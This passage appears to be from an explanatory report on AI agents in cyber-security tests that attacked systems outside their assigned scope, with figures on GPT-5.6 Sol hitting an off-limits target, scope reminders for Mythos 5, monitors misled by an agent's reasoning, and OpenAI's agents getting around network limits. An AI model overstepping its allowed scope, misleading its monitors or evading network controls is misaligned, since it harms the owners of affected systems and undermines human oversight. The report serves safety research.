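OpenAI then designed a test in which the target determines whether an attack is acceptable. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which was off limits to the agent. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it solved its assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in an unusual setting, so it can't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

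Telling an agent which systems are in scope helps, but the effect may not last. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| When the reminder appeared | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
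| Never | 0% |

The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the start would be weak protection. Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

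### When more context misleads

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test setups, since the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It partly withdrew this explanation after closer study. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

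Monitoring whole sequences of actions can still fail, because the record includes the agent's own explanations, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody. A monitor therefore also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as who owns the machine the agent has reached.

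Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But such safeguards could also have blocked the attacks that the tests required, so the testers had switched them off. Network limits avoid this problem because they can allow an attack on one machine and prevent the same attack on another.

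AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Either measure can fail. OpenAI's agents got around the limits it had placed on their network access. OpenAI's new misalignment monitor for customers runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes.
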